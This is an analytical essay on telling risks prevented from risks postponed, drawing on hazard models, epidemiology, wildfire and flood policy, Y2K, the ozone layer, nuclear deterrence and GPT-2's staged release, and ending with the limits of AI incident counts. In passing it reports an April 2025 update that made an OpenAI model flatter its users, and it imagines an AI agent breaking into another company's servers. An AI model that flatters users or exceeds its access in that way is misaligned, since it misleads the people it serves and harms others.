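Statisticians describe the timing of an event with the hazard rate, λ(t), which is the chance that the event happens in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of getting through the period without the event is e^(−H), and a graph of that probability over time is a survival curve. The probability that the event ever happens is 1 − e^(−H), where H covers the whole time that the danger lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year H is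 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. It is slightly below 12% because a catastrophe can strike in a later month only if none has struck before.

In these terms, risk avoided lowers the total, while risk postponed leaves it unchanged and moves the hazard to later dates.

### Three worlds

Suppose powerful AI brings ten dangerous years, each with a 5% chance of catastrophe, after which the danger ends. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A safeguard that halves the yearly risk raises that chance to 0.975^10, or about 78%. If developers instead wait three years and then go through the same ten years at 5% each, the chance is still about 60%.

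| Chance of no catastrophe by the end of | Unprotected world | Safer world (rate halved) | Delayed world (three-year wait) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Year 6 | 74% | 86% | 86% |
| Year 10 | 60% | 78% | 70% |
| Year 13 | 60% | 78% | 60% |

The delayed world has the best early record because its danger does not begin in the first three years, which are therefore certain to be clean. The safer world has a 7% chance of a catastrophe in that time, so three clean years are 1.08 times as probable under delay as under the halved rate. That ratio is too small to justify changing one's mind, but it favours the wrong policy, the one that left the total risk unchanged. Near the end of the sixth year, a clean record becomes equally probable in both worlds. After thirteen years, when the danger is over in all three worlds, a clean record is still only 1.3 times as probable in the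 safer world as in the delayed one.

Postponement still has value because everyone gets three more years. Whether a delay also avoids risk depends on what ends the danger. The example assumes that the danger lasts ten years whenever it starts. But suppose it ends on a fixed date, because defenders will finish securing the world's software in year ten whether or not developers wait. The delay then leaves only seven dangerous years, and the chance of escape is 70%. Or suppose that researchers use the wait to find better safeguards, which cut the later annual risk from 5% to 4%. The chance of escaping all ten dangerous years is then 66%, so the delay has avoided some of the risk and postponed the rest.

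Most real delays are probably mixtures like this. All of them look identical for the first three years, so a government can't find out which kind of delay it has by waiting for something to go wrong.

### Risks of waiting and risks of moving

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which grow with time as long as some condition lasts, from step risks, which come from a single transition. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risks "transition risks". *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of a step risk. The risk from superintelligent AI jumps when someone builds such a system and then probably stops growing, because either the catastrophe has happened or the AI can prevent later ones.

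Delay alone does not reduce a step risk. A 40% gamble in 2030 is still a 40% gamble in 2033 if nobody has learned anything by then. State risks, meanwhile, continue during the delay. If humanity faces a 1% yearly risk from other causes until advanced AI can remove it, waiting three more years lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 60% to 58%. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports that he judged such state risks to be low compared with the step risk from AI. If he is right, waiting adds little risk, but it still achieves little unless somebody uses the time to make the step safer.

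In Gan's model, AI poses both state and step hazards. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, so it accrues every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues to accrue. The absence of disaster during a pause is therefore some evidence about the safety of models already in use, but almost none about the next one.

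Research done during a delay can matter much more than the delay itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses a similar model, puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if AI develops at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. In that model, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. If that year comes before the dangerous development starts, the later cumulative hazard falls to about 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe to about 39%, excluding the state hazard of the year itself. A year of delay without this research would leave the chance at 75% or slightly above.

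Nobody has measured either of those inputs. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The models show what a delay has to accomplish, but they are not evidence that a particular delay has accomplished it.

Economists have also described the reverse of the delayed world. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological development can raise the risk in each period in the short run while lowering the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. A society that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. It also gets rich sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. The 2025 version of the paper makes clear that the argument assumes some risky technology already exists, since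 speed would have no such advantage if halting development were perfectly safe.

Their argument depends on whether hurrying makes each step more dangerous. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), changing only the date of risky experiments leaves the cumulative risk unchanged, but faster growth increases step risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the speed. Suppose that doubling the speed quadruples the monthly hazard. Going at half speed then takes twice as many months at a quarter of the monthly hazard, which halves the cumulative hazard and cuts a 40% step risk to about 23%. Gan's model leaves out this effect by assuming that step hazard depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. That assumption seems doubtful to the extent that people need time between steps to find out what went wrong, and it matters a good deal when estimating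 what a slowdown achieved.

### Cases prevented and cases delayed

Out of 1,000 copies of the unprotected world, about 401 would have had a catastrophe after ten years, compared with about 302 out of 1,000 copies of the delayed world. A researcher who stopped counting then would report that delay had prevented about 100 catastrophes. Three years later, the delayed group would also have reached 401, and the difference would have disappeared.

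Longer follow-up fixes that mistake, but not a deeper difficulty that epidemiologists found in their own data. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) imagined soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and a perfect comparison group shows that 18 would have developed it anyway. The radiation accounts for six extra cases, but it may have harmed more than six people, because it could also have brought on the disease earlier in some of the other 18.

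Greenland and Robins gave two biological accounts that fit these numbers equally well. In one, the radiation causes mutations in six soldiers and does nothing to the others. In the other, it brings every case forward by five years. Six soldiers who would have fallen ill after the study ended now fall ill during it, and the other 18 fall ill five years sooner, so the radiation harmed all 24. Studying more soldiers would not show which account is right, because the excess of cases would be the same under both at any sample size.

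*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes a cause that was necessary for the disease to occur when it did from one that was necessary for it to occur at all. A comparison group shows how many cases by the end of the study belong to the second kind. Finding the rest requires strong assumptions about how the exposure works in the body. Greenland and Robins add that the same limit applies to prevention. A study of a protective treatment can estimate how many fewer people fell ill by a given date, but it generally can't show how many of those who did fall ill had their illness delayed. The missing cases can't all be counted as permanently prevented either, because some of those people may fall ill after the study ends.

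Robins and Greenland's example treats each soldier's fate as fixed in advance, but the limit does not arise only from that assumption. In a companion paper in 1989, they reached parallel results for a model in which chance helps to decide who falls ill.

Rates can mislead in a similar way. Greenland and Robins describe an exposure that halves everyone's remaining life. Under their assumptions about how long people live, this doubles the death rate, and the usual formula attributes only half of the deaths to the exposure, although it shortened every life. In the reverse case, a treatment that doubles everyone's remaining life halves the death rate, and a reader could easily think it saves half the patients and does nothing for the rest.

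Epidemiologists can draw survival curves because they have many patients and a comparison group, but observers of AI catastrophe have neither. The medical result is useful mainly as a warning that more counting would not settle the matter. Even with thousands of comparable worlds, counting catastrophes up to a given date would not show which ones a safeguard had prevented for good and which it had only delayed past that date.

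### Deaths prevented, restated as days gained

Doctors reporting a drug's benefit must also choose whether to say that it prevented deaths or postponed them, because every patient dies eventually. In *The effect of statins on average survival in randomised trials* (2015), Kristensen, Christensen and Hallas calculated how long statins, a group of drugs widely used against heart disease and stroke, postpone death. The usual summary is the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one death. If that number is 40, it suggests that one patient benefits and the other 39 get nothing. Kristensen and colleagues thought it more plausible that the drug slows the disease in everyone and delays death past the end of the trial for one patient in 40.

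They took 11 randomised trials, each with at least 1,000 patients and at least two years of follow-up, and measured the area between the survival curves of the treated and untreated groups by enlarging the published graphs and counting pixels. That area equals the average postponement of death within the trial. The median postponement was 3.2 days in trials of people without existing cardiovascular disease and 4.1 days in trials of people who had it. The largest was 27 days, after 5.8 years of treatment. In the same trials, patients who received statins had about 11% lower odds of dying, a figure that makes the benefit sound much larger.

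The average gains are only a few days largely because they were counted only until the trials stopped. Suppose a drug saves one patient in a hundred from dying within five years, and the survival curves for treated and untreated patients separate steadily. The average gain during the trial is only about nine days. If the saved patient lives another ten years, the average gain rises by 36 days, but the trial's average doesn't include them. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledged that they measured only the gain during the trials, and that studies with longer follow-up disagreed about what happens afterwards. They also had to assume that all treated patients gain equally, which nobody has established. They still advised doctors to prescribe statins according to the guidelines.

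Longer follow-up can show whether a treatment that reduces deaths from one cause also reduces deaths overall, provided that researchers count deaths from every cause. *Long-Term Effects of Statin Treatment in Elderly People* followed older, high-risk patients for an average of 8.6 years, by which time 42% had died. Deaths from coronary heart disease were 20% lower among those who had received the statin, but overall mortality was no lower, because a trend towards more deaths from strokes and other cardiovascular causes offset the gain.

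In the same calculation for the three worlds, the three-year delay adds an average of 1.06 years without catastrophe over the first ten years, compared with the unprotected world, and halving the rate adds 1.01, so delay looks slightly better. Over thirty years, the delay adds 1.2 years and the halved rate adds 4.6, because the safer world keeps its advantage permanently. Days of postponement are a more accurate measure than deaths prevented when the outcome is inevitable, but if the danger can end, they undervalue prevention unless somebody keeps tracking outcomes long after it does.

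### When waiting makes the later event larger

A postponed catastrophe can be larger than the original would have been. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a rule that crews should control every wildfire by ten o'clock the next morning. But putting out a fire leaves behind the brush and dead wood it would have burned, which can feed a later fire.

The evidence that this happened is strongest in the dry pine forests of the western United States. Scars in old tree rings show that mild fires used to pass through many of these forests every few years or decades, clearing the undergrowth and sparing most large trees. Decades of suppression let the forests grow dense, and fires there now more often kill whole stands. Mark Kreider and colleagues described a second mechanism in *Fire Suppression Makes Wildfires More Severe* (2024). Crews mostly put out fires that burn in mild weather, so the fires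 that escape them burn in the worst conditions. In their simulations, this bias had a larger effect over a human lifespan than either the build-up of fuel or climate change alone. The simulations show that the mechanism could be important, but they can't show how much of the damage in any actual forest comes from it.

Researchers have disagreed about whether suppressing fires in shrubland makes later fires worse. The geographer Richard Minnich used satellite images from 1972 to 1980 to compare southern California, where crews fought fires, with the Mexican side of the border, where they mostly did not. He found that suppression reduced the number of fires but not the area burned, so the California fires were larger. But the two sides also differ in wind and land use. In 1999 Jon Keeley and colleagues examined California's fire records back to 1910 and found that shrubland fires had not grown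 larger and that the area burned had not fallen. They suggested that suppression had been offsetting the extra fires started by a growing population, which would mean that firefighters had been preventing damage all along. The argument that suppression lets fuel build up is also weak for forests that naturally burn only once in a century or more, because a few decades of suppression change little there.

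A levee, by contrast, does prevent smaller floods, but the settlement behind it grows. The American geographer Gilbert White described this problem in the 1940s, and researchers call it the levee effect. Suppose a levee cuts the chance of a flood from one in ten a year to one in a hundred. Expected yearly damage falls as long as the damage from a single flood grows less than tenfold. The levee can therefore be a good investment even if it makes the worst flood more damaging, though a government especially concerned about the worst case might reasonably refuse it.

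Some of the better evidence comes from the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where areas with different levels of flood protection have existed side by side since the 1960s. Ruknul Ferdous and colleagues found in 2020 that better-protected areas were more densely populated, and that death rates in the 2017 floods were lower where protection was weaker. This fits the levee effect, but governments also tend to build levees where many people already live or soon will, so the levees may not have caused the denser settlement. The obvious counterexample is the Netherlands, which keeps large numbers of people and much of its wealth behind sea defences and has had no disaster comparable to the 1953 flood, when more than 1,800 people died there. Believers in the levee effect would say that those defences have not yet faced a severe enough test.

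A delay in AI development could make later development more dangerous in a similar way. In Gan's scenario, the computing power available to a developer quadruples in a year. A developer that paused for a year and then returned to its usual share of computing for research would advance twice as fast as it would have without the pause. If faster advances are more dangerous, the pause would have increased the later danger. Gan's developer avoids this by using an eighth of its computing for capability research when it restarts, instead of half, and following the original schedule a year late. A pause may therefore need both an end date and a rule for how fast development resumes.

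### Data that would separate the two

Fire researchers can tell whether danger is building up before the next great fire by measuring how much fuel lies on each hectare. AI researchers likewise have to measure whatever the future hazard depends on before a disaster occurs. For the restriction on Mythos, that means tracking how many of the flaws the model found remain unfixed as attackers get closer to having an equally capable one.

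A mediocre measurement of this kind can be stronger evidence than many years without a catastrophe. Suppose that a test of safeguards gives a good result four times in five if the yearly rate of catastrophe has halved, and one time in five if developers have only postponed the risk. One good result then favours the halved rate by 4 to 1, compared with 1.3 to 1 from thirteen years without a catastrophe. As with the expert testers described earlier, someone first has to establish how often the test gives a good result in each case.

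Dates also help if people record when the danger began as well as when each harm occurred. Suppose a company gives a second group of customers access to a model six months after the first. If the delay only postpones ordinary misuse, the two groups' survival curves will match once researchers plot both against time since access began. If the company fixed real weaknesses in those six months, the second group's curve will stay higher. The comparison needs similar customers and enough incidents to draw the curves, so it is practical only for common harms. Whether the result also applies to catastrophes depends on whether the same safeguards prevent both common harms and catastrophes.

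## Past disasters that did not happen

People have argued for years over whether certain disasters that did not happen were prevented. Scientists have largely settled the question for the ozone layer, but the arguments about the millennium bug, the long absence of a world war and the release of GPT-2 continue, mostly because people could measure less in those cases.

### The millennium bug

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so a machine might read 2000 as 1900. Many people expected this fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, to disrupt payrolls, power supplies and air traffic on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent between $200 billion and $500 billion on repairs, according to Slate's explainer *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* One New York man was charged a $91,000 late fee for a rented video, but the failures that followed were small, either because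 the repairs had worked or because the bug had never been very dangerous.

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) compared countries that spent heavily on Y2K repairs with countries that did not, to judge whether the repairs had prevented a disaster. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and most of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. A British group, Taskforce 2000, told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. But computers in those countries kept working, and small firms and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few problems. Quiggin concluded that the repairs had prevented some minor trouble and that most of the money was wasted.

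Quiggin's other test relied on financial years. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), he noted that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. A more cautious estimate uses the rule of three, by which zero failures in 1999 are compatible with an expected three, making the upper bound for 2000 about six. Six failures would still be far from the collapse people feared, but this bound depends on Gartner's 35%, which was a guess and would be too high if most of the danger lay in systems that used only the calendar date.

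Defenders of the repairs replied that other countries relied less on computers. John Hamre, then US deputy defence secretary, conceded that Pentagon analysts might have wrongly assumed that the rest of the world did business as Americans did. Quiggin accepts the explanation of lower reliance for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, because the bug was supposed to be worst in old code. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* offers a different defence: big companies in Italy and Spain did not ignore the problem, and countries that started early paid more and then helped the rest.

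If countries that spent early on Y2K repairs helped those that spent late, the comparison between them is unreliable. An untreated group shows what would have happened without the treatment only if the treatment doesn't also affect that group. An unvaccinated child in a well-vaccinated school seldom catches measles because the other children are vaccinated. Similarly, when an American software company corrected a program, its Italian customers could use the corrected version. Quiggin answers that engineers were supposed to be checking vast numbers of individual devices, which nobody could do for Italy from abroad, and he asks why Australia did not copy Italy's strategy. He is right about the devices, but his question about copying is weaker, because if every country had waited, there would have been no corrected programs for any of them to use.

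The Y2K bug was real. When Chrysler tested an assembly plant by setting its clocks forward to the end of 1999, the security system locked everyone in. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Some faults were missed. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions a US spy satellite that stopped working for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

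Quiggin reads the surveys as support for "fix on failure", a policy of repairing most systems only when they break and a few critical ones in advance. The evidence supports him on ordinary systems. It is much weaker for banks and power companies, because Italy had put its limited effort into those critical systems, so they had received at least some repairs in advance on both sides of the comparison.

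Nobody had planned a better comparison, and hardly anyone wanted one afterwards. Australia's only official report on its Y2K programme was 17 pages long. Quiggin blames incentives. An official who argued for waiting risked being blamed for any failure, while one who argued for repairs could credit them if no disaster followed. He recalled in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory" when no disaster came.

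### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases rise into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The chlorine survives each reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. In 1987 governments agreed to a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, that restricted CFCs and similar chemicals. The huge ozone losses that scientists had predicted did not happen, and a sceptic could reasonably have asked whether they would have happened without the treaty.

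Scientists could not observe a world without the Montreal Protocol, so they first checked whether the treaty had reduced chlorine in the stratosphere as intended. In 2006, satellite measurements showed about 3.6 parts per billion of chlorine in the upper stratosphere, falling by 0.8% a year. A computer model that included the treaty's controls gave a peak of 3.4 parts per billion and the same rate of decline.

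Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, then ran that model without the treaty. They assumed CFC production grew by 3% a year from 1974, far below the 12–17% annual growth of earlier years. In this "world avoided", 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin has more than doubled during summer in the northern middle latitudes.

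The difference in chlorine is even larger. Newman and colleagues combined chlorine and bromine in one measure, counting each bromine atom as 60 chlorine atoms because it destroys ozone more efficiently. The natural level is about 1.2 parts per billion, and the actual level peaked at about 4.3 around 2002. By 2050, the level falls to 2.8 with the controls but reaches 29.6 without them.

Nobody can check the simulated 2065 against a real one, but there are good reasons to trust the chemistry. Laboratories had measured the reactions, the model reproduced past ozone levels fairly well, and a simpler model with different chemistry and air movements produced similar losses. The economics is less reliable, because Newman and colleagues assumed that nobody would have cut CFC production while most of the ozone layer disappeared. They admit that they can't predict how high CFC levels would have gone.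 But they found that ozone fell roughly in proportion to the rise in chlorine, so a reader who thinks 3% growth is too high can look up the loss at a lower chlorine level.

Because scientists knew that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone and could measure chlorine levels, they could see that the treaty was working decades before the ozone layer recovers. CFCs last a long time in the atmosphere, so ozone returns slowly, but the danger falls as chlorine does. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have gone about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from WMO, the UN's weather agency. WMO also cites the latest complete official assessment, from 2022, which found that if policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic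 and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is out, and the full report will follow at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's success, because weather can hide the improvement shown by the chlorine measurements. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. At its peak, the hole covered 10.5 million square miles, about 90% of the record set in 2000. In ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), Newman estimated that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals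 had still been at their 2000 level, which would have put it close to or above the record.

The remaining dispute is about how fast the ozone layer will recover. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that much more escapes. Together with space debris, these emissions could delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Governments therefore have a chance to close this gap in the treaty before it results in lost ozone.

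### The long peace

The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the long peace. Scholars disagree about whether the chance of a very large war has fallen.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked how surprising the long peace since 1945 would be if the underlying risk of war had not changed. He took 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and built models in which wars start at random at a constant average rate and vary in size as much as real wars do. Sizes vary so much that, among the larger wars, one that kills ten times as many soldiers is only about 3.4 times rarer. The models often produced quiet periods like the one since 1945, and violent ones like the decades before it. Clauset calculated that the postwar pattern would have to last another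 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

Large wars are so rare that it is hard to tell whether their rate has changed. Clauset defined them as the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars he studied. Nineteen began in the 117 years up to 1939, and five in the 64 years after that. The rate seems to have halved, from one every six years to one every 13. If the earlier rate is the right baseline, those five wars favour a halved rate over an unchanged one by more than 5 to 1. But ten of the earlier 19 began between 1914 and 1939. Before 1914, a large war began only about every ten years, and with that rate as the baseline, the five wars slightly favour an unchanged rate over a halved one.

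Five wars in 64 years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from one war every five and a half years to one every 39 years. The record is therefore consistent with a very large fall in the danger, but it doesn't prove that the danger fell. Clauset's data also stop in 2003, so they miss Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

*Forecasting* (2020), a long review of prediction methods, concludes that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. Its chapter on war warns that the long peace may be a case of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named for a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. It quotes a Victorian writer who marvelled, during the Crimean War, that his country had just had nearly forty years of peace. The review's conclusion goes too far, because decades of peace are some evidence. But the strength of that evidence depends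 heavily on which earlier period one picks for comparison, and people usually pick 1945 as the turning point because they already know what came before and after.

The best-known case for a real decline is the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker agrees that wars start more or less at random and that another huge one could happen. But he argues that many kinds of violence, including murder and judicial torture, fell over centuries, and that trade, democracy, international organisations and changed attitudes explain why rich countries stopped fighting one another. On this view, counting every war between states is a poor test because it mixes the countries that changed most with those that changed least.

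Clauset accepts much of this. In his later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he acknowledges substantial evidence for a real trend, based on mechanisms that make war less likely, and attributes part of the century-long wait to the small number of wars. Civil wars are about three times as numerous and would give a larger sample, but they may have different causes. He also suggests that whatever reduces war in the short run could promote it later, for example through backlash, which would mean that the long peace has partly postponed the risk of war.

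Pinker and Clauset disagree mainly about how far a plausible cause can make up for a short record. It can when people have tested the cause separately, as chemists did with chlorine. Nobody can test in a laboratory whether trade prevents world wars, and Europe traded heavily before 1914.

### Deterrence or luck

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, there would still be a 44% chance of going 81 years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 92%, so the peaceful record is only about twice as likely under the lower risk. Yet over the next century, the chance of nuclear war would be about 63% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one.

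Believers in deterrence credit nuclear weapons themselves with preventing war between the superpowers. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that leaders become very cautious when there is even a small chance that retaliation would destroy their cities. The United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin and Cuba without fighting each other directly, as this theory would predict.

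The political scientist Scott Sagan studied how the American military handled its nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described accidents and false alarms that could have led to war, and argued that no large organisation can be as reliable as deterrence requires. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, later said that luck had prevented a nuclear war.

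Both sides can be right, because they are mostly describing different wars. Fear of retaliation explains why no leader chose a nuclear war, but it gives much less protection against one that begins when an officer wrongly believes that missiles are on their way. The political scientist John Mueller holds a third view, that nuclear weapons made little difference because the Second World War had already put the great powers off fighting another war like it.

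Deterrence may also have worked like a levee, making war between great powers rarer but the worst possible war far more destructive. In that case, it could have brought the eighty-one quiet years its supporters promised and still not have been worth the risk. Judging that would require knowing the remaining yearly risk, which can't be determined from the record.

### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months. A small version came out in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), in November. OpenAI feared abuses including misleading news, impersonation and automated spam.

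OpenAI's partners ran tests in the interval. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of articles that the models had written. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the version released in August scored 6.72, and the one from May scored 6.07. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. These results show that the model could produce credible text and be adapted for propaganda, but most of that capability was already public by August.

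The last stage of the delay also became something close to an experiment in August 2019, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, released their own copy of the full model. The copy had cost about $50,000 in computing. For more than two months before OpenAI's own release, anyone could use a model of that size without OpenAI's permission. No visible wave of abuse followed either release. If the delay had only postponed a large danger, that danger should have appeared once the full model was public.

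Misuse of GPT-2 might have gone unnoticed. In October 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used it to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance and submitted them to a US government website. They made up more than half of all the comments on the proposal, and volunteers could not tell them from human ones. Weiss told the officials what he had done, but a lobbyist doing the same thing would have had no reason to tell them. Influence campaigns did use OpenAI's later models. In 2024 the company announced that it had stopped five of these campaigns, and none seemed to have gained a much larger audience by using the models.

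Critics conclude that the danger was small, that restricting the model achieved little once others could copy it, and that OpenAI had taught the industry to advertise its products by calling them dangerous. Defenders answer that the nine months of restriction were worthwhile as practice for a more dangerous model, because they gave researchers time to test detectors and gave OpenAI a procedure to start from.

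The critics have the stronger case about GPT-2 itself, since the copy and the years of open access that followed suggest that the model was never very dangerous. But OpenAI did not have that evidence in February 2019, so its caution may have been reasonable. The value of the rehearsal is harder to judge, because it depends on whether later releases went better as a result, and nobody can observe how they would have gone without it.

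### What made some cases easier to settle

| Case | Comparison group | Known mechanism | Measured level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | Countries and firms that spent little, though repairs spread to them | Clear for old software, doubtful for most devices | None; nobody counted the faulty systems still in use |
| Ozone layer | None | Chlorine destroys ozone, as laboratory tests confirmed | Chlorine in the stratosphere |
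| War between great powers | Earlier periods, which give different answers | Several, all disputed | None that both sides accept |
| Nuclear war | None | Deterrence, which mainly covers deliberate war | Number of warheads, with an unknown relation to risk |
| GPT-2 | A copy that outsiders released early | Plausible, but hardly tested in real use | None; nobody counted machine-written deception |

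A comparison group matters less than one might expect. The ozone case is the best settled, even though it had no comparison group. People still argue about how far the repairs spread in the Y2K case, which did have one, but the comparison narrowed the dispute. Few people now believe that every small firm needed to check its machines before the new year, and the remaining disagreement is about the critical systems that almost everyone repaired.

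Measuring the level of a hazard is of little use without knowing how that level affects harm. The world's nuclear arsenals fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today, a much larger drop than chlorine has had so far. Nobody can say how much this reduced the risk, because 12,000 warheads are still enough for a catastrophe and a false alarm can happen with any number of them.

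## What counts of AI incidents measure

Several organisations now keep public lists of AI incidents. One of these, the AI Incident Database, covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Volunteers submit cases, mostly from news stories, and a leaderboard encourages them to submit more. The database groups all reports of the same event under a single incident. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

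The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar list called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on reputable news media. Its definition of an incident is narrower because it requires actual harm, and events that could plausibly have led to harm count as hazards. Both lists depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

The Stanford AI Index publishes a yearly count of incidents based on the AI Incident Database. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, give its figures as 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of about 55% each year. They take the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. That may be true, but the count could have risen just as much if AI were becoming much safer.

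### Three reasons a count can change

The number of incidents on a list is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = harms per use × amount of use × share of harms recorded

The amount of use is the exposure. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can interpret a raw count without separating exposure from the other two. Epidemiologists face the same problem in an outbreak, because the number of reported cases depends on how many people doctors test as well as on how many are ill. The table uses invented numbers to show what can happen to the count.

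| | Harms per million tasks | Tasks | Actual harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 | 100 million | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Safer systems, wider use | 4 | 500 million | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| More dangerous systems, less news coverage | 15 | 100 million | 1,500 | 5% | 75 |
| Safer systems, better reporting | 5 | 100 million | 500 | 60% | 300 |

The count of AI incidents can be highest where there is the least harm, because it also depends on how much people use the systems and how much journalists report. For example, the count could double if systems became safer but people used them five times as much, and it could fall by a quarter if systems became more dangerous but journalists lost interest.

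The Stanford figures rose about 2.4-fold from 2023 to 2025. If use grew tenfold in that time and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harms per use fell by about three quarters. But if that share fell to a quarter of its 2023 level because reporters became less likely to cover a given harm, harms per use hardly changed. The count alone can't show which of these happened, because it depends on use, harms per use and the share of harms recorded.

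A count also gives every incident the same weight. A chatbot that invents a refund policy adds one to the total, and so would an agent that breaks into another company's servers.

### How harms drop out of the record

A harm can appear in an incident database only if somebody notices it. If an insurer's AI system wrongly rejects a patient's claim, the patient may assume that the rejection was correct. Companies miss many failures too. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they used, and only 9% of small firms did. Automated monitoring helps but doesn't catch everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

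Someone must then connect the harm with AI. A patient, for example, sees a letter from an insurer with no explanation of how the insurer reached its decision. Even when everyone knows that an AI agent was involved, finding out what went wrong may require its activity logs and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases usually don't have these. Sometimes the developer is also unsure of the cause. When an update in April 2025 made one of OpenAI's models flatter its users, OpenAI could offer only a hypothesis about which changes were responsible.

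The insurer's staff may notice the mistake and correct it without recording it. If they do record it, they have to decide whether a fault that rejected 5,000 claims is one incident or 5,000, and Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on this question. The insurer then has to tell somebody outside the company, and it has good commercial reasons not to.

An incident that becomes public enters a news-based list only if a journalist covers it and a volunteer or search program finds the article. Mengesha and colleagues note that such lists contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widely spread harms. Few companies help fill these gaps. Wei and Heim (2026) report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

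Last, the event has to fit the list's definition. If a clerk had caught the mistake before the letter went out, the AI Incident Database could still include it as a near harm, but it would not be an incident under the OECD's definition.

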